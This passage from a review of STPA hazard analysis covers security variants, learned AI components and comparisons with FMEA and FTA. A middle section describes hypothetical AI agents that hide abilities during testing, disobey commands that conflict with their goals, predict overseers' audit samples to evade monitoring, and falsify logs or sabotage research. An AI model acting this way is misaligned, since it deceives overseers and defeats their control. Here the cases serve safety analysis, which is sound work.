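| Elevation of privilege | Someone with a login for reading maintenance data uses it to control the motors | "Cut motors" in flight |

A checklist like this works quickly on familiar technology. Yu warns that methods starting from threats depend on databases and past experience, so they are less efficient for new kinds of system and may miss new kinds of attack. They also tend to examine components one at a time, but an attack can exploit interactions between components that are each secure.

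*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) reaches a compatible conclusion from an analysis of a ship. STRIDE was good at listing the threats to each component. STPA-Sec offered a set of causal factors but no threat model for deriving new ones. Analysts still had to study the components in detail to find out how someone could compromise the engine controller. The paper recommends using the threats from STRIDE as an input to STPA-Sec. CORAS, the third method compared, uses diagrams of assets, threats, risks and remedies, which helped show how a threat could spread.

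### Leaks that leave the controls alone

Two rows of the STRIDE table do not lead to an unsafe control action. The eavesdropper who copies images of gardens does not change how the drone flies, so an analyst could complete the table of unsafe control actions for "descend" without thinking of the theft. An AI agent that calls outside tools could similarly leak data in a request that otherwise works as intended.

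According to Yu, STPA-Sec tends to miss such losses because analysts examine what a command does but pay little attention to the channel that carries it, and because they leave out anything that plays no part in control. For example, when a garage updates a car's software, the control structure shows requests and responses, and the analysts look for illegal requests that the car accepts or valid responses that get lost. The diagram doesn't prompt them to consider whether someone is reading the data in transit.

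Yu's variant, STPA-DFSec, replaces the control structure with a diagram of data flows. The diagram's basic unit is a function that receives and outputs data, such as "encrypt" or "transmit". Analysts consider what happens if each function does not run, runs in a harmful way or takes too long. They then look for causes in the function itself, its inputs, whatever calls it, its computing resources and its links.

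Yu tried both versions on a simplified digital key, which lets a driver lock and unlock a car over Bluetooth. STPA-Sec produced the scenario that someone had maliciously modified the phone's software. The data-flow version split this into three scenarios: the phone skips encryption but reports success, uses a forged key, or runs an altered encryption algorithm. A programmer could act on these more directly, but they did not show what the driver was trying to do, because registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same encryption function.

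Yu listed leaked information as a vulnerability at the start of both analyses, and the STPA-Sec analysis found that registration could succeed while exposing the user's password. It also included an eavesdropper who decrypts the data in transit. The comparison therefore does not support the stronger claim that STPA-Sec overlooks confidentiality. Analysts who list leaked data as a loss can evidently find leaks with STPA-Sec, although its guide words do not direct them to look for leaks. STPA-DFSec also gives no way to rank the scenarios it produces.

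In *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) combined STPA-Sec with other methods and applied them to the ReVolt, a three-metre scale model of an autonomous cargo ship. Turning the control structure into a data-flow diagram led them to five threats they had not found with STPA-Sec alone, most of them involving missing encryption. Misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse a system's normal functions, added two. An attack tree added one, a way of tampering with the boat's Wi-Fi. A diagram of the work process added another, a malicious operator who installs a keylogger to learn about the boat's movements and cargo. A modelling language for social relationships added none.

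These numbers are too small to rank the methods, and the researchers had already analysed the same boat in an earlier study, so they may have noticed more this time with any method. The types of threat are better evidence than the counts, because one would expect analysts who concentrate on commands to overlook missing encryption.

Torkildson and colleagues then did the security analysis before the safety analysis. This time they included data flows not directly involved in steering the boat, such as a 4G connection, and identified more links that needed encryption. An attacker who compromised one of these links could cause an unsafe control action, so the exercise was relevant to safety too. Yu objects that a data-flow diagram based on a control structure leaves out whatever the control structure leaves out. The criticism is fair for the first half of the study, but the researchers added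 the missing flows in the second half.

### From abstract diagrams to real components

A control structure can leave out the hardware that its components share. In the drone's diagram, the camera and the heat camera would appear as two sources of information about the landing spot. If both send their data through the same circuit board, an attacker who takes over the board can falsify both. Engineers can draw the control structure before choosing any circuit boards, which makes STPA useful early in a project but also means the diagram cannot show this weakness.

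In STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017, analysts write security constraints alongside the safety constraints and map the abstract control structure to the physical components and networks that implement it. They can then trace a flaw in a particular device to the commands it could affect. Friedberg and colleagues demonstrated the method on a power-grid example, where they connected security flaws to their physical consequences and used those connections to choose remedies.

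A drawback of the extra detail is that analysts cannot apply some STPA-SafeSec techniques until the design is final or the system exists, as Howard (2019) points out in *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton. By then, changes are expensive.

### A separate step for the adversary

Howard's version, SE-STPA, has a separate step for considering attackers. An earlier version left them to the analysis of loss scenarios, as STPA-Sec does. When Howard tried it on a smart electricity meter, that step became too complicated because analysts had to look for the remaining accidental causes and nearly all the security problems at once. Howard then analysed the meter again and considered two adversaries separately, an insider and a customer who wants to cheat the supplier.

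In the final version, the analysts describe each adversary's resources and intentions. They mark every controller and link open to interference as a "manipulation point", and assign each adversary a number of these points in proportion to the threat. For the delivery drone, a casual thief might get only the landing marker, while a criminal gang might get the marker, the satellite signal and an operator's account. Checking the marker against the drone's position would stop the thief but not the gang. This version uses some of the threat knowledge that Young and Leveson postpone, without requiring a finished design.

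Howard applied the final version to a system of several drones, with adversaries that included nation states, activists, curious individuals and people who do harm unintentionally. The analysis identified hazards in how the system checked commands. For instance, a drone's first route could take effect before the command had passed validation, and the system could report the validation result incorrectly. Howard revised the control structure in response. Howard also used a mathematical model to check the constraints for contradictions, but left industrial trials and direct comparisons with rival methods to future work.

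Howard includes people who do harm unintentionally, disagreeing with Young, who associated accidents with well-meaning people and security losses with malicious ones. Howard thinks this division suits a military organisation, where users are more disciplined than elsewhere. In an ordinary workplace, people reuse passwords or turn off security features that get in their way, and attackers take advantage. Some controls serve both safety and security. For example, a login that restricts a machine to trained staff keeps out both intruders and untrained colleagues. An emergency stop button that anyone can press prevents this restriction from becoming a danger.

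Howard considers the adversary after analysing control actions, so that analysts already know which safe behaviour an attacker might disrupt. Torkildson and colleagues recommend starting with security, because its wider search for data flows can reveal unsafe control actions that would otherwise be missed. After the safety analysis, they would return to the attackers to look for the causes of its findings.

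## What changes when a component is learned from data

Engineers can look up what a conventional control program is supposed to do and read the instructions that make it do so. They can't do this for the delivery drone's detector. Its developers fed photographs labeled "clear" or "not clear" into a program with many adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changed the numbers until the program's answers mostly matched the labels. Nobody wrote a rule for telling an empty lawn from one with a child on it, and nobody can easily work one out from the numbers.

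STPA's four steps need little alteration for AI. In that respect, *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils* (Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo, 2024) is reasonable in maintaining that the fundamental principles of communication and control remain the same and that only the complexity changes. However, learned components break at least five of the assumptions that engineers bring to those steps.

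### Five broken assumptions

Investigators of the Mars Polar Lander could identify the sentence missing from its software requirements because they had a written specification to check. A learned component has no written specification of its inner rules. The nearest equivalent is its training data or, in reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error), the score that rewards good behaviour. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, analyse an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning and warn that a developer may leave a secondary goal out of the score. If the score penalised hitting the car in front but not braking hard with a lorry close behind, the brake could earn a perfect score in training and still cause a crash.

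Engineers also expect a new version of a component to behave like the old one except where somebody has changed it. If the drone's developers add photographs of people lying down and retrain the detector, it may recognise those people more often but miss more dogs, because training adjusts the same numbers for both. Some systems change without a new release. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) studies a program under development in Canada that tailors insulin doses to each patient. As the program adapts, test results from January may no longer apply to the doses it gives in June.

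FMEA relies on knowing how a component can fail. A valve fails in much the same ways in any plant, but the ways a learned component fails can change with its surroundings. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cummings cited Cruise, which brought its self-driving cars to San Francisco without training them sufficiently on articulated buses. A list of failures compiled in a city without such buses would not have included failures involving them.

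The boundary of the system also becomes harder to draw. Rismani and her co-authors also analysed a Dutch program meant to warn of blood infections in premature babies before doctors suspect them. The team preparing the data might include medical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. The program could then learn to detect the doctor's concern and give its warning too late to be useful. The danger would appear on the ward, but its cause would be a dataset prepared before the program existed. STPA analysts usually draw the boundary around whatever people can control. Developers control the data and the design of a model but not what it learns, so a boundary around the model alone does not work well.

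Lastly, engineers assume that a machine has no aims of its own. A system has an aim in this sense if it keeps working towards some result even when people command otherwise, whether or not it has feelings. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent trained to place a high value on privacy. An intelligence agency uses the agent to search private chats for bomb threats, and it leaves some threats unreported because a report would identify the people in the chat. When a pump fails to carry out a command, engineers don't have to consider whether the command conflicts with something the pump learned to value.

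### Controller and controlled process at once

Analysts could draw the drone's detector as either a source of feedback or a controller, and they have the same choice with the program for premature babies. The program's warnings are feedback if the hospital lets doctors ignore them, but the program controls the doctors if the hospital requires them to act on the warnings.

An AI system can also be both a controller and a controlled process, as Barrett and colleagues point out. The insulin program controls a pump, while its developers train, monitor and update the program. The program's process model may be wrong about the patient's condition, and the developers' process model may be wrong about the program. A better glucose sensor would correct only the first error.

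Unlike a valve, a capable AI may have a model of the people overseeing it. If it can predict when they will inspect it, it might behave well only during inspections. The feedback the overseers receive would then be misleading even though every log and sensor worked.

### Prompts for each part of the control loop

In December 2025, Barrett and colleagues published AI-specific prompts for writing loss scenarios in step 4 of STPA. The prompts list ways an AI might cause problems such as missing feedback or a wrong process model.

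They cover a single loop, in which human overseers control a system that contains an AI. The overseers act on the system through actuators, which are mostly ways of changing software: new instructions, a retrained model, extra filters or an emergency shutdown. Sensors return information about how the AI and the surrounding system are behaving. For each part of the loop, the framework gives short loss scenarios and links them to properties such as speed, deception or the ability to act independently. Four of them read as follows in paraphrase:

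| Part of the loop | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Control algorithm (the overseers' decision rules) | The overseers know they should switch the AI off but don't, because their organisation depends on it |
| Process model (the overseers' beliefs about the AI) | The overseers underestimate the AI, because it gained abilities unexpectedly or hid them during testing |
| Controlled process (the system containing the AI) | The AI obeys commands only when they do not interfere with its own goals |
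| Actuator | The AI avoids carrying out a genuine command by treating the person who sent it as an impostor |

The sensor prompts concern an AI that supplies false or partial information, or more than people can process in time. Delays matter most when the AI acts faster than its overseers can respond. The overseers must then base their commands on predictions of what it will do, and those predictions may be poor.

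The problem in the first row is not unique to AI. For example, a bank may be unable to switch off an ageing mainframe. The next two rows add more to ordinary STPA, because engineers do not normally ask whether a component has concealed its abilities or has a reason to disobey.

Analysts can also use the table in reverse. A safety team starts from a hazard and works back to properties of the AI, while a regulator might start from a property such as deception and look up the hazards it could cause.

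### The demonstration on a chat monitor

Barrett and colleagues tried out the prompts on the hypothetical chat-monitoring system, in which a messaging company gives an intelligence agency access to the chats of suspected terrorists. An AI agent reads the chats and reports any planned bombing to a human intelligence officer. Overseers check samples of both reported and unreported chats and compare the agent's reports with intelligence from other sources. They can update the agent, change the terms it looks for, add another round of screening or take it out of service.

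The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bomb threat. The four types of unsafe control action apply to the overseers, who might leave an inadequate agent in service, update a good one unnecessarily and introduce errors, withdraw a bad one too late, or return it to service before it is safe.

The prompts give possible reasons. The overseers might miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples. Adding one keyword to its instructions might make it less accurate overall, because nobody can predict how the new word will interact with what it has learned. Approval and testing might delay an update while the suspects switch to new code words.

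In another scenario, the agent disobeys for a good reason. The overseers order it to report every chat containing a certain term. The agent learns that this would produce more false alarms than the human staff could handle, so it does not comply. The overseers notice the missing reports and put the order into effect anyway, which makes them more likely to overlook a real threat. A rule that the AI must always obey would not have prevented this.

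The most troubling scenario involves an agent that can predict which chats the overseers will sample. It follows its instructions for those chats and ignores them elsewhere. Suppose that it has missed 40 threats among 10,000 unreported chats, and that the overseers check 500 of the 10,000 at random. Each missed threat has a 95 per cent chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is about:

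1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

If the agent can predict the sample, the chance falls to zero, and checking 1,000 chats instead of 500 would not help. The overseers would need a sampling method the agent cannot predict, or feedback that does not depend on it, such as the intelligence from elsewhere.

Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply, and many of the generic prompts fitted the case. This is weak evidence that it would help anyone else, since they wrote the prompts, invented the system they analysed and did not compare their results with those of analysts working without the prompts. They also chose a narrow set of losses. They mention people affected by false alarms in one row of the results, but do not list wrongful suspicion of an innocent person as a separate loss.

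In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge their framework's limits. The list of prompts is incomplete, and it covers only the operation of a system, not its design or training. It leaves out groups of interacting AI agents, systems that improve themselves or modify their own training, systems without a single controller, and controllers that combine people with AI. These omissions are serious because Carlucci and colleagues are most concerned about AI systems that can change their developer's code and infrastructure, and potentially the pipelines used to train and evaluate them.

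### From data collection to deployment

If a dataset can cause a hazard, analysts also need to study the people who prepare it, but few have done so. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to learning systems and found that most modelled only the system in operation. Only two also modelled its development.

Qi and colleagues' own variant, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. The incomplete score for the emergency brake then becomes an unsafe control action by a developer, which an analysis of the car alone would not include. DeepSTPA also extends the control structure to the layers inside the model, which is less convincing. For example, it treats a setting that makes a layer extract too little detail from an image as an unsafe control action. That setting is a fixed design choice, and calling it a command adds little to what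 a machine-learning engineer would check anyway. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSTPA takes more time and is harder to use than ordinary STPA.

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both STPA and FMEA to products that generate images from written descriptions. They interviewed eight people who built or evaluated such products and held workshops with 15 artists. They then examined three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and using the product to plan a film. Using STPA, they identified 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions for the three stages, although they did not intend the lists to be complete. Each analysis of one stage took the lead researcher about 10 to 12 hours.

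Both methods revealed that the filter that removes non-English text from the training data may also delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Artists from those groups might then be unable to generate images using their own vocabulary. STPA also revealed problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethics and safety might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. In the finished product, the product team adjusts the image model but never sees the results from the output filter, which another team designed.

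The same approach would add the team that approves a detector for flight to the drone analysis as a new controller. Approving a detector when its training photographs include too few people lying down would be an unsafe control action. One possible cause is that the test pilots' reports never reach the people who collect the photographs. The designers could correct this without understanding what the detector has learned, but they still would not know how many photographs were enough.

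Rismani, Dobbe and Moon turned this kind of analysis into PHASE, a guideline for people without training in safety engineering. They developed it from three cases (the infection warning, the insulin program and an image generator) and tested a draft on four graduate students. PHASE traces each harm to the people who could prevent it, and the losses it covers include privacy, diversity and creativity as well as injury. Its control diagrams do not capture collaboration or informal influence between colleagues well. Mylius reports in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) that Ayvali's *Beyond Alignment* (2025) also applies STPA to the wider process of developing AI.

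### When nobody knows the model's aims

These analyses can improve how people build and supervise a model, but researchers disagree about how much they help when the model's aims are unknown. Mylius argues that they remain useful because hazards also arise in the system around the model. A company may use input filters, output monitoring, identity checks and an incident team, and these can interact badly whatever the model's aims are. For example, the monitoring staff and the incident team may each expect the other to shut the system down, so neither does.

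Barrett and colleagues add that STPA has always dealt with people, who are also hard to understand and sometimes deceptive. A chief executive can control an organisation of thousands whose combined abilities far exceed the executive's own. However, they accept that AI may differ in speed and in the scale at which it could deceive. Another weakness in the comparison is that an executive can rely on employees to report one another and on courts to punish fraud, and it is unclear what would play those roles among copies of the same model.

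The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which shares its title with Leveson's book, was written by someone who modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute. It recommends systems thinking but warns that AI could "act back" on every level of the control structure. For example, an AI might falsify the logs that a company relies on, sabotage research or influence a regulator through lobbying. The analysts' diagram would then show controls that the AI could weaken, which makes the problem one of security as well as safety.

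Some object that present-day fixes cannot scale to superintelligence. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* replies that aviation safety also developed incrementally, through decades of learning from failures. But that process depended on investigators being able to see failures and the industry being able to correct them afterward. A model that hides its aims may show no warning failures before a severe one, and people might not be able to regain control afterward.

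Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework could apply to AI far more capable than today's. They suggest that if such a system were uncontrollable, modelling it could still help designers recognise this and decide not to build it. STPA could reveal that a control was missing, such as a way to shut the system down. It would be much less likely to reveal that the controls were all present but too weak, because it does not measure their strength. No one can yet reliably predict a model's aims from its training, which is a problem for safety cases for AI as well as for STPA.

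The disagreement is narrower for particular safeguards. In the chat-monitoring system, checking a random sample of the messaging company's own records would be informative whatever the agent's aims, as long as the agent couldn't predict the sample or alter the records. Reading the agent's explanations would help only if they were honest. Analysts can use STPA to show that checking the records depends on fewer assumptions about the agent, but they need security testing and tests of the agent itself to find out whether it could tamper with the records.

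This supports Carlucci and colleagues' view that system-level analysis complements model testing. They also caution that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards from the same sources. Those differences are likely to be larger when an agent's aims are unknown, because an analyst who doesn't consider that the agent might predict the sample has no reason to protect the sample.

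## Experiments and comparisons with older methods

Brakes, train doors and aircraft instruments are better than AI for testing whether STPA improves on the older methods, because engineers already know how to apply the older methods to them. In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods had found, and many more. They also write that it took much less time and money. The only support they cite is a set of presentations at STPA workshops. Other researchers have also compared the methods, some of them before the handbook appeared, and their results only partly support these claims.

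### Twenty-one students and three systems

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FMEA and FTA. They knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had done so. Their participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart with some background in embedded software but little experience of safety analysis. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system, so that students could not carry over what they had learned about a system from one task to the next.

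| System | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train door controller | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
| Anti-lock brakes | FMEA | FTA | STPA |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance system | FTA | STPA | FMEA |

Before each task, the group received two hours of training in the method. It then had two hours to analyse the system and agree on a list of software safety requirements, such as a rule that the train's doors must stay shut while it moves. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner scored each of the nine lists by a measure they called recall:

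recall = requirements reported with one method ÷ requirements reported with all three methods

They calculated coverage the same way, but counted types of requirement, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs. The averages were as follows.

| Measure | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Coverage of requirement types | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

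The coverage figures in the paper's text, 0.60 for FMEA and 0.30 for FTA, are medians, according to its table of results. STPA's average coverage is only slightly higher than FMEA's, by less than one type of requirement in ten.

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equal. For effectiveness, it was 0.021 between STPA and FMEA and 0.001 between STPA and FTA, both below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The extra time STPA took was also significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, though they rated STPA more applicable than FMEA.

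### Recall without an answer key

Recall usually means the share of the right answers that somebody finds, which requires a list of right answers. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no such list, so they divided by whatever the students had reported. The three averages therefore add up to 1:

0.443 + 0.326 + 0.231 = 1.000

The same holds for each system. Only one set of shares fits the published averages, medians and standard deviations, and the smallest whole numbers that produce it are these:

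| | STPA | FMEA | FTA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 9 | 6 | 4 | 19 |
| Another system | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| The remaining system | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The true counts may be multiples of these, and the published figures don't show which row belongs to which system. STPA came first on all three systems, but in the last row it led by only one requirement in ten.

If two groups had reported the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total, the shares would have added up to more than 1. Either no two groups reported the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a train door, or the total includes duplicates. The figures therefore can't show whether STPA found everything the older methods found. In the first row, STPA's nine requirements might include all six from FMEA, or none of them, in which case a team that dropped FMEA would lose all six. Abdulkhaleq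 and Wagner also don't report checking whether the requirements were correct or important, so a long list of trivial requirements would have scored well.

The scoring of coverage probably favoured STPA somewhat. The researchers sorted the requirements into types using a NASA guidebook and Leveson's own classification of control flaws, and STPA directs analysts towards those flaws.

The p-values also make the result look stronger than it is. The students wrote group reports, so each method has only three scores. The statistical test assumes that the scores vary independently, but within each system, a larger share for STPA means smaller shares for the other methods.

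The time limit may have worked against STPA. The published figures fit STPA sessions of 112, 115 and 120 minutes, so one group probably used its full two hours and might have found more with longer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is less efficient because it took longer, but they did not allow for how much each group produced. Dividing the average share by the average time reverses the order:

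- STPA: 0.443 ÷ 116 ≈ 0.0038 per minute
- FMEA: 0.326 ÷ 94 ≈ 0.0035 per minute
- FTA: 0.231 ÷ 88 ≈ 0.0026 per minute

The STPA groups were about 10 per cent more productive per minute than the FMEA groups. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners with two hours of training list more software requirements with STPA than with FMEA. It is weaker evidence of what experienced analysts would achieve, because two hours is a twentieth of the training that Thomas considers proper.

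### Emergency braking: STPA against FMEA

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared the contents of the two methods' lists to see what each had missed. They applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a coming collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. They wanted an independent test because earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA had come from people who created STPA or helped to develop it.

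Those earlier comparisons favoured STPA. Japan's space agency had used FTA in certifying the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an unmanned craft that carries supplies to the International Space Station. Ishimatsu and colleagues reported that STPA identified all the causes in the older analyses and others involving software, design and system integration. Fleming and colleagues applied STPA to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, and identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses.

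Sulaman and a colleague had already carried out the STPA of the braking system. Beer, a software-testing consultant, then did the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the STPA results. He used a version of FMEA adapted to software, which made it a stronger alternative to STPA than a plain list of broken parts would have been.

FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA identified 22, though many of them would count as failure modes or unsafe control actions under stricter definitions. Sulaman and colleagues report that 13 were common to both, 8 came only from FMEA and 9 only from STPA. However, their table of matches and the percentages in the paper both imply that 11 came only from STPA. Two of the STPA hazards are broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so the 13 shared FMEA hazards correspond to only 11 of the 22 from STPA.

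Either way, STPA missed eight hazards, at least two of them serious. In one, a software defect prevents the brakes from switching from automatic to manual control. Beer gave this hazard the top severity score, and its risk priority number of 80 tied for the highest in the analysis. *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA* (Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper on the STPA alone, had suggested that the method could help analysts with limited experience identify a complete set of catastrophic hazards. The failed switch to manual braking is a counterexample from the same system.

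The other is an attacker who impersonates a measuring device. Beer scored it 5 out of 5 for severity but only 1 for likelihood, which gave it a priority number of 15 out of 125. Sulaman and colleagues call the number misleading in this case.

FMEA and STPA found more similar kinds of hazard than STPA's supporters would expect. Software errors made up 5 of the 8 hazards that only FMEA found and about 8 of the 11 that only STPA found. Two of STPA's 11 involved interactions between components, while none of FMEA's 8 did. Neither method found any human errors, perhaps because the driver has little to do with this system. STPA did give more detailed causes, especially delayed or missing signals, which Sulaman and colleagues attribute to its four types of unsafe control action.

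A defender of STPA could reply, probably correctly, that the switch to manual braking is a command, so a careful analyst would have put it in the control structure and examined it. But a defender of FMEA could also say that a careful analyst would have found most of the 11 hazards that Beer missed. If every omission is the analyst's fault, no comparison can count against either method, and the claim that STPA finds everything describes only what an ideal analyst would find.

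### Second looks at the wheel brake

The best-known comparison in aviation uses an aircraft wheel brake, a worked example in the guideline ARP 4761. Leveson and four co-authors reanalysed it with STPA in 2014. A notice on a system-safety mailing list, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, quotes their conclusion that STPA identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. In the abstract of a related conference paper, *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, the researchers say they believe the existing process is too limited for modern, software-intensive aircraft.

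Matthew Squair, another member of the list, pointed out that the comparison was between STPA and a worked example from a guideline. Such an example is there to teach the procedure, so it may well be less thorough than a manufacturer's analysis of a real brake.

Ladkin (2014), a safety researcher at Bielefeld University, answered under the same heading that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but warned against generalising from it. His example was the pressure vessel in the *Fault Tree Handbook* of 1981, which several authors, including Leveson and Ladkin's own group, had analysed again. Ladkin judged his group's fault tree more complete than the others. Someone who analyses a familiar example can build on the earlier answer, so part of the improvement comes from repeating the analysis, whatever the method.

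In 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson modelled an example from Leveson's book in Alloy, a language for checking designs by logic. According to Ladkin, this revealed problems that the STPA of the example had missed. Jan Sanders, in Ladkin's group, then applied another method and found problems that Jackson seemed to have missed.

Ladkin nevertheless agreed with Leveson that the traditional methods are inadequate. He cited a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005 and an Airbus A330 in 2008, both of which pitched up or down without a command from the pilots. The traditional methods had not identified the software problems responsible, and he thought they clearly never could have. But he disagreed with Leveson about the remedy. He expected engineers to gain a great deal by adding completeness checks to FMEA and FTA, without learning a new model of accidents.

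### Thirty-one unsafe control actions in a stall warning

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. A stall-warning system measures this angle and shakes the pilot's control column if it gets too steep. If the pilot does not respond, the system pushes the column forward to lower the nose. *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems* (Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi, 2026) applies FTA, STPA and functional hazard assessment (FHA) to a system developed in India. In FHA, engineers list the ways an aircraft's functions could fail and rate how serious each failure would be.

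| Method | Results | Found only by this method |
|---|---|---|
| FHA | 8 failure conditions | 2 |
| FTA | 12 minimal cut sets | 3 |
| STPA | 31 unsafe control actions | 9 |

The nine additions from STPA concern timing and interactions between components. One is a late push on the control column when a sensor's signal keeps dropping out. The older analyses could plausibly miss this, because a fault tree built from failed parts has no obvious place for a command that arrives late.

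The five items that STPA did not produce are evidence against the claim that it finds everything, but less clear evidence than the missed braking hazards. Two came from FHA and concern only severity, which STPA does not rate. The other three came from FTA and are combinations of faults, which STPA analysts could have included in their loss scenarios.

STPA added less than the total of 31 suggests. Three entries repeat the same command, type of error and hazard as three others, and six repeat for the co-pilot what the table already lists for the pilot. The table also omits the context in which each command would be unsafe. Nanda and colleagues say the older methods missed two critical problems, one of which is a wrong angle reading that the pilots are not told about. However, their own FHA lists an unannounced error in the angle and rates it catastrophic. STPA may have added the circumstances,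 which they describe as extreme manoeuvres, to a hazard the FHA had already identified.

They recommend using STPA to find unsafe commands, FHA to rate severity and FTA to check the design against numerical targets. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, however, concludes that STPA is a better choice than FHA for systems made up of several interacting, software-intensive parts.

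### Accidents hidden from the analysts

A fairer test is to choose a system that has already had an accident, hide the accident from the analysts and see which of them identify its cause. Their results can then be checked, in part, against what actually happened. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the American power industry, sponsored such a study of a system that injects coolant into a reactor at high pressure. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describe it as a blind study of which methods could identify the accident.

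Leveson and Thomas write that in some cases of this kind only STPA found the cause. EPRI's wider research on digital control systems concluded more cautiously that no single method dealt with all their hazards. Nuclear engineers then combined STPA with fault trees in a procedure called HAZCADS. Combining them doesn't disprove the claim about STPA, because a plant with numerical targets needs fault trees anyway.

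*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which about 20 experts learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that had already gone through the standard assessments. The experts came from the American, European and Brazilian aviation regulators, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. The organisers then revealed safety problems that had appeared in operation, which neither the experts nor the original teams had known about. According to the report, the experts had found real flaws in design, requirements and human interaction that the original teams had overlooked.

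This is the most realistic of the comparisons, and the participants had no obvious reason to overpraise the method. But the body of the report consists mainly of their opinions. It doesn't give the number of flaws they found, the number of revealed problems they missed or the number of their warnings that were false alarms. No fresh team repeated the standard assessment, so the benefit of STPA can't be separated from the benefit of a second look.

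Most of the experts also believed that STPA would have caught the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably than current practice. But they answered after discussing what had gone wrong, when the causes were much easier to see. A separate count of hits and misses would have been especially useful because Thomas, the lead author, wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

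### Does STPA save time?

None of these comparisons shows STPA taking much less time than an older method. The students took 22 minutes longer with it than with FMEA. For the braking system, Sulaman and colleagues did not measure the time precisely, but estimated afterwards that the two methods had taken about the same time. The STPA analysis took about three weeks alongside other work, starting from a finished diagram of the system. Nanda and colleagues found that STPA required the most modelling effort of their three methods.

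STPA could still plausibly save time on larger systems. An FMEA includes failures that turn out to be harmless, so a machine with 2,000 parts and three failure modes each needs 6,000 rows. An STPA team starts with a few hazards and, as Fleming and colleagues point out, can stop refining a cause once it finds an effective way to deal with that cause. The train door in the student experiment had four main components, so STPA had few harmless failures to skip. STPA might also save money by revealing a flaw before anyone builds it into the system, but that saving would appear in the total project cost, not in the hours spent on analysis.

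Training and expert help add to the cost. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team typically has limited success without an experienced facilitator, and that learning to facilitate usually takes years of work on large STPA projects. They also report that people who already know another method often struggle most with the change of mindset. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report on its trial of STPA suggests that knowing the limitations of other methods may have helped its staff learn STPA.

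### The same system, a different analyst

These studies do not clearly separate the effect of each method from the effect of the people using it. In the braking comparison, different people used each method, and Beer might have missed some of Sulaman's hazards even if both had used STPA. In the student experiment, three groups used STPA, but each analysed a different system, so their lists were not comparable. The same three researchers carried out all the stall-warning analyses. This removes differences between people, but what they learned from one method could have influenced what they found with the next.

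Separating the effect of the method from the effect of the team would require several teams for each method, all working on the same system. Suppose that two STPA teams each found 20 hazards but had only 10 in common. Half of each list would depend on who did the work, so a similar gap between an STPA team and an FMEA team would not be evidence that the methods differ. If the STPA teams had 18 of the 20 in common, that gap between the STPA and FMEA teams would be strong evidence of a real difference.

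Such a test would also need a list of the system's actual weaknesses to check the results against. For security, a red team could supply part of that list, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists. This is one reason the comparison with red teams that Young and Leveson planned would be more informative than counting scenarios. A red team's failure to break in would prove much less, since another attacker might have more time or skill.

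Even without an answer key, the overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of what both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For the braking system, STPA found 22 hazards. FMEA found 19 after merging those that match the same STPA hazard, and 11 appear on both lists. The estimated total is:

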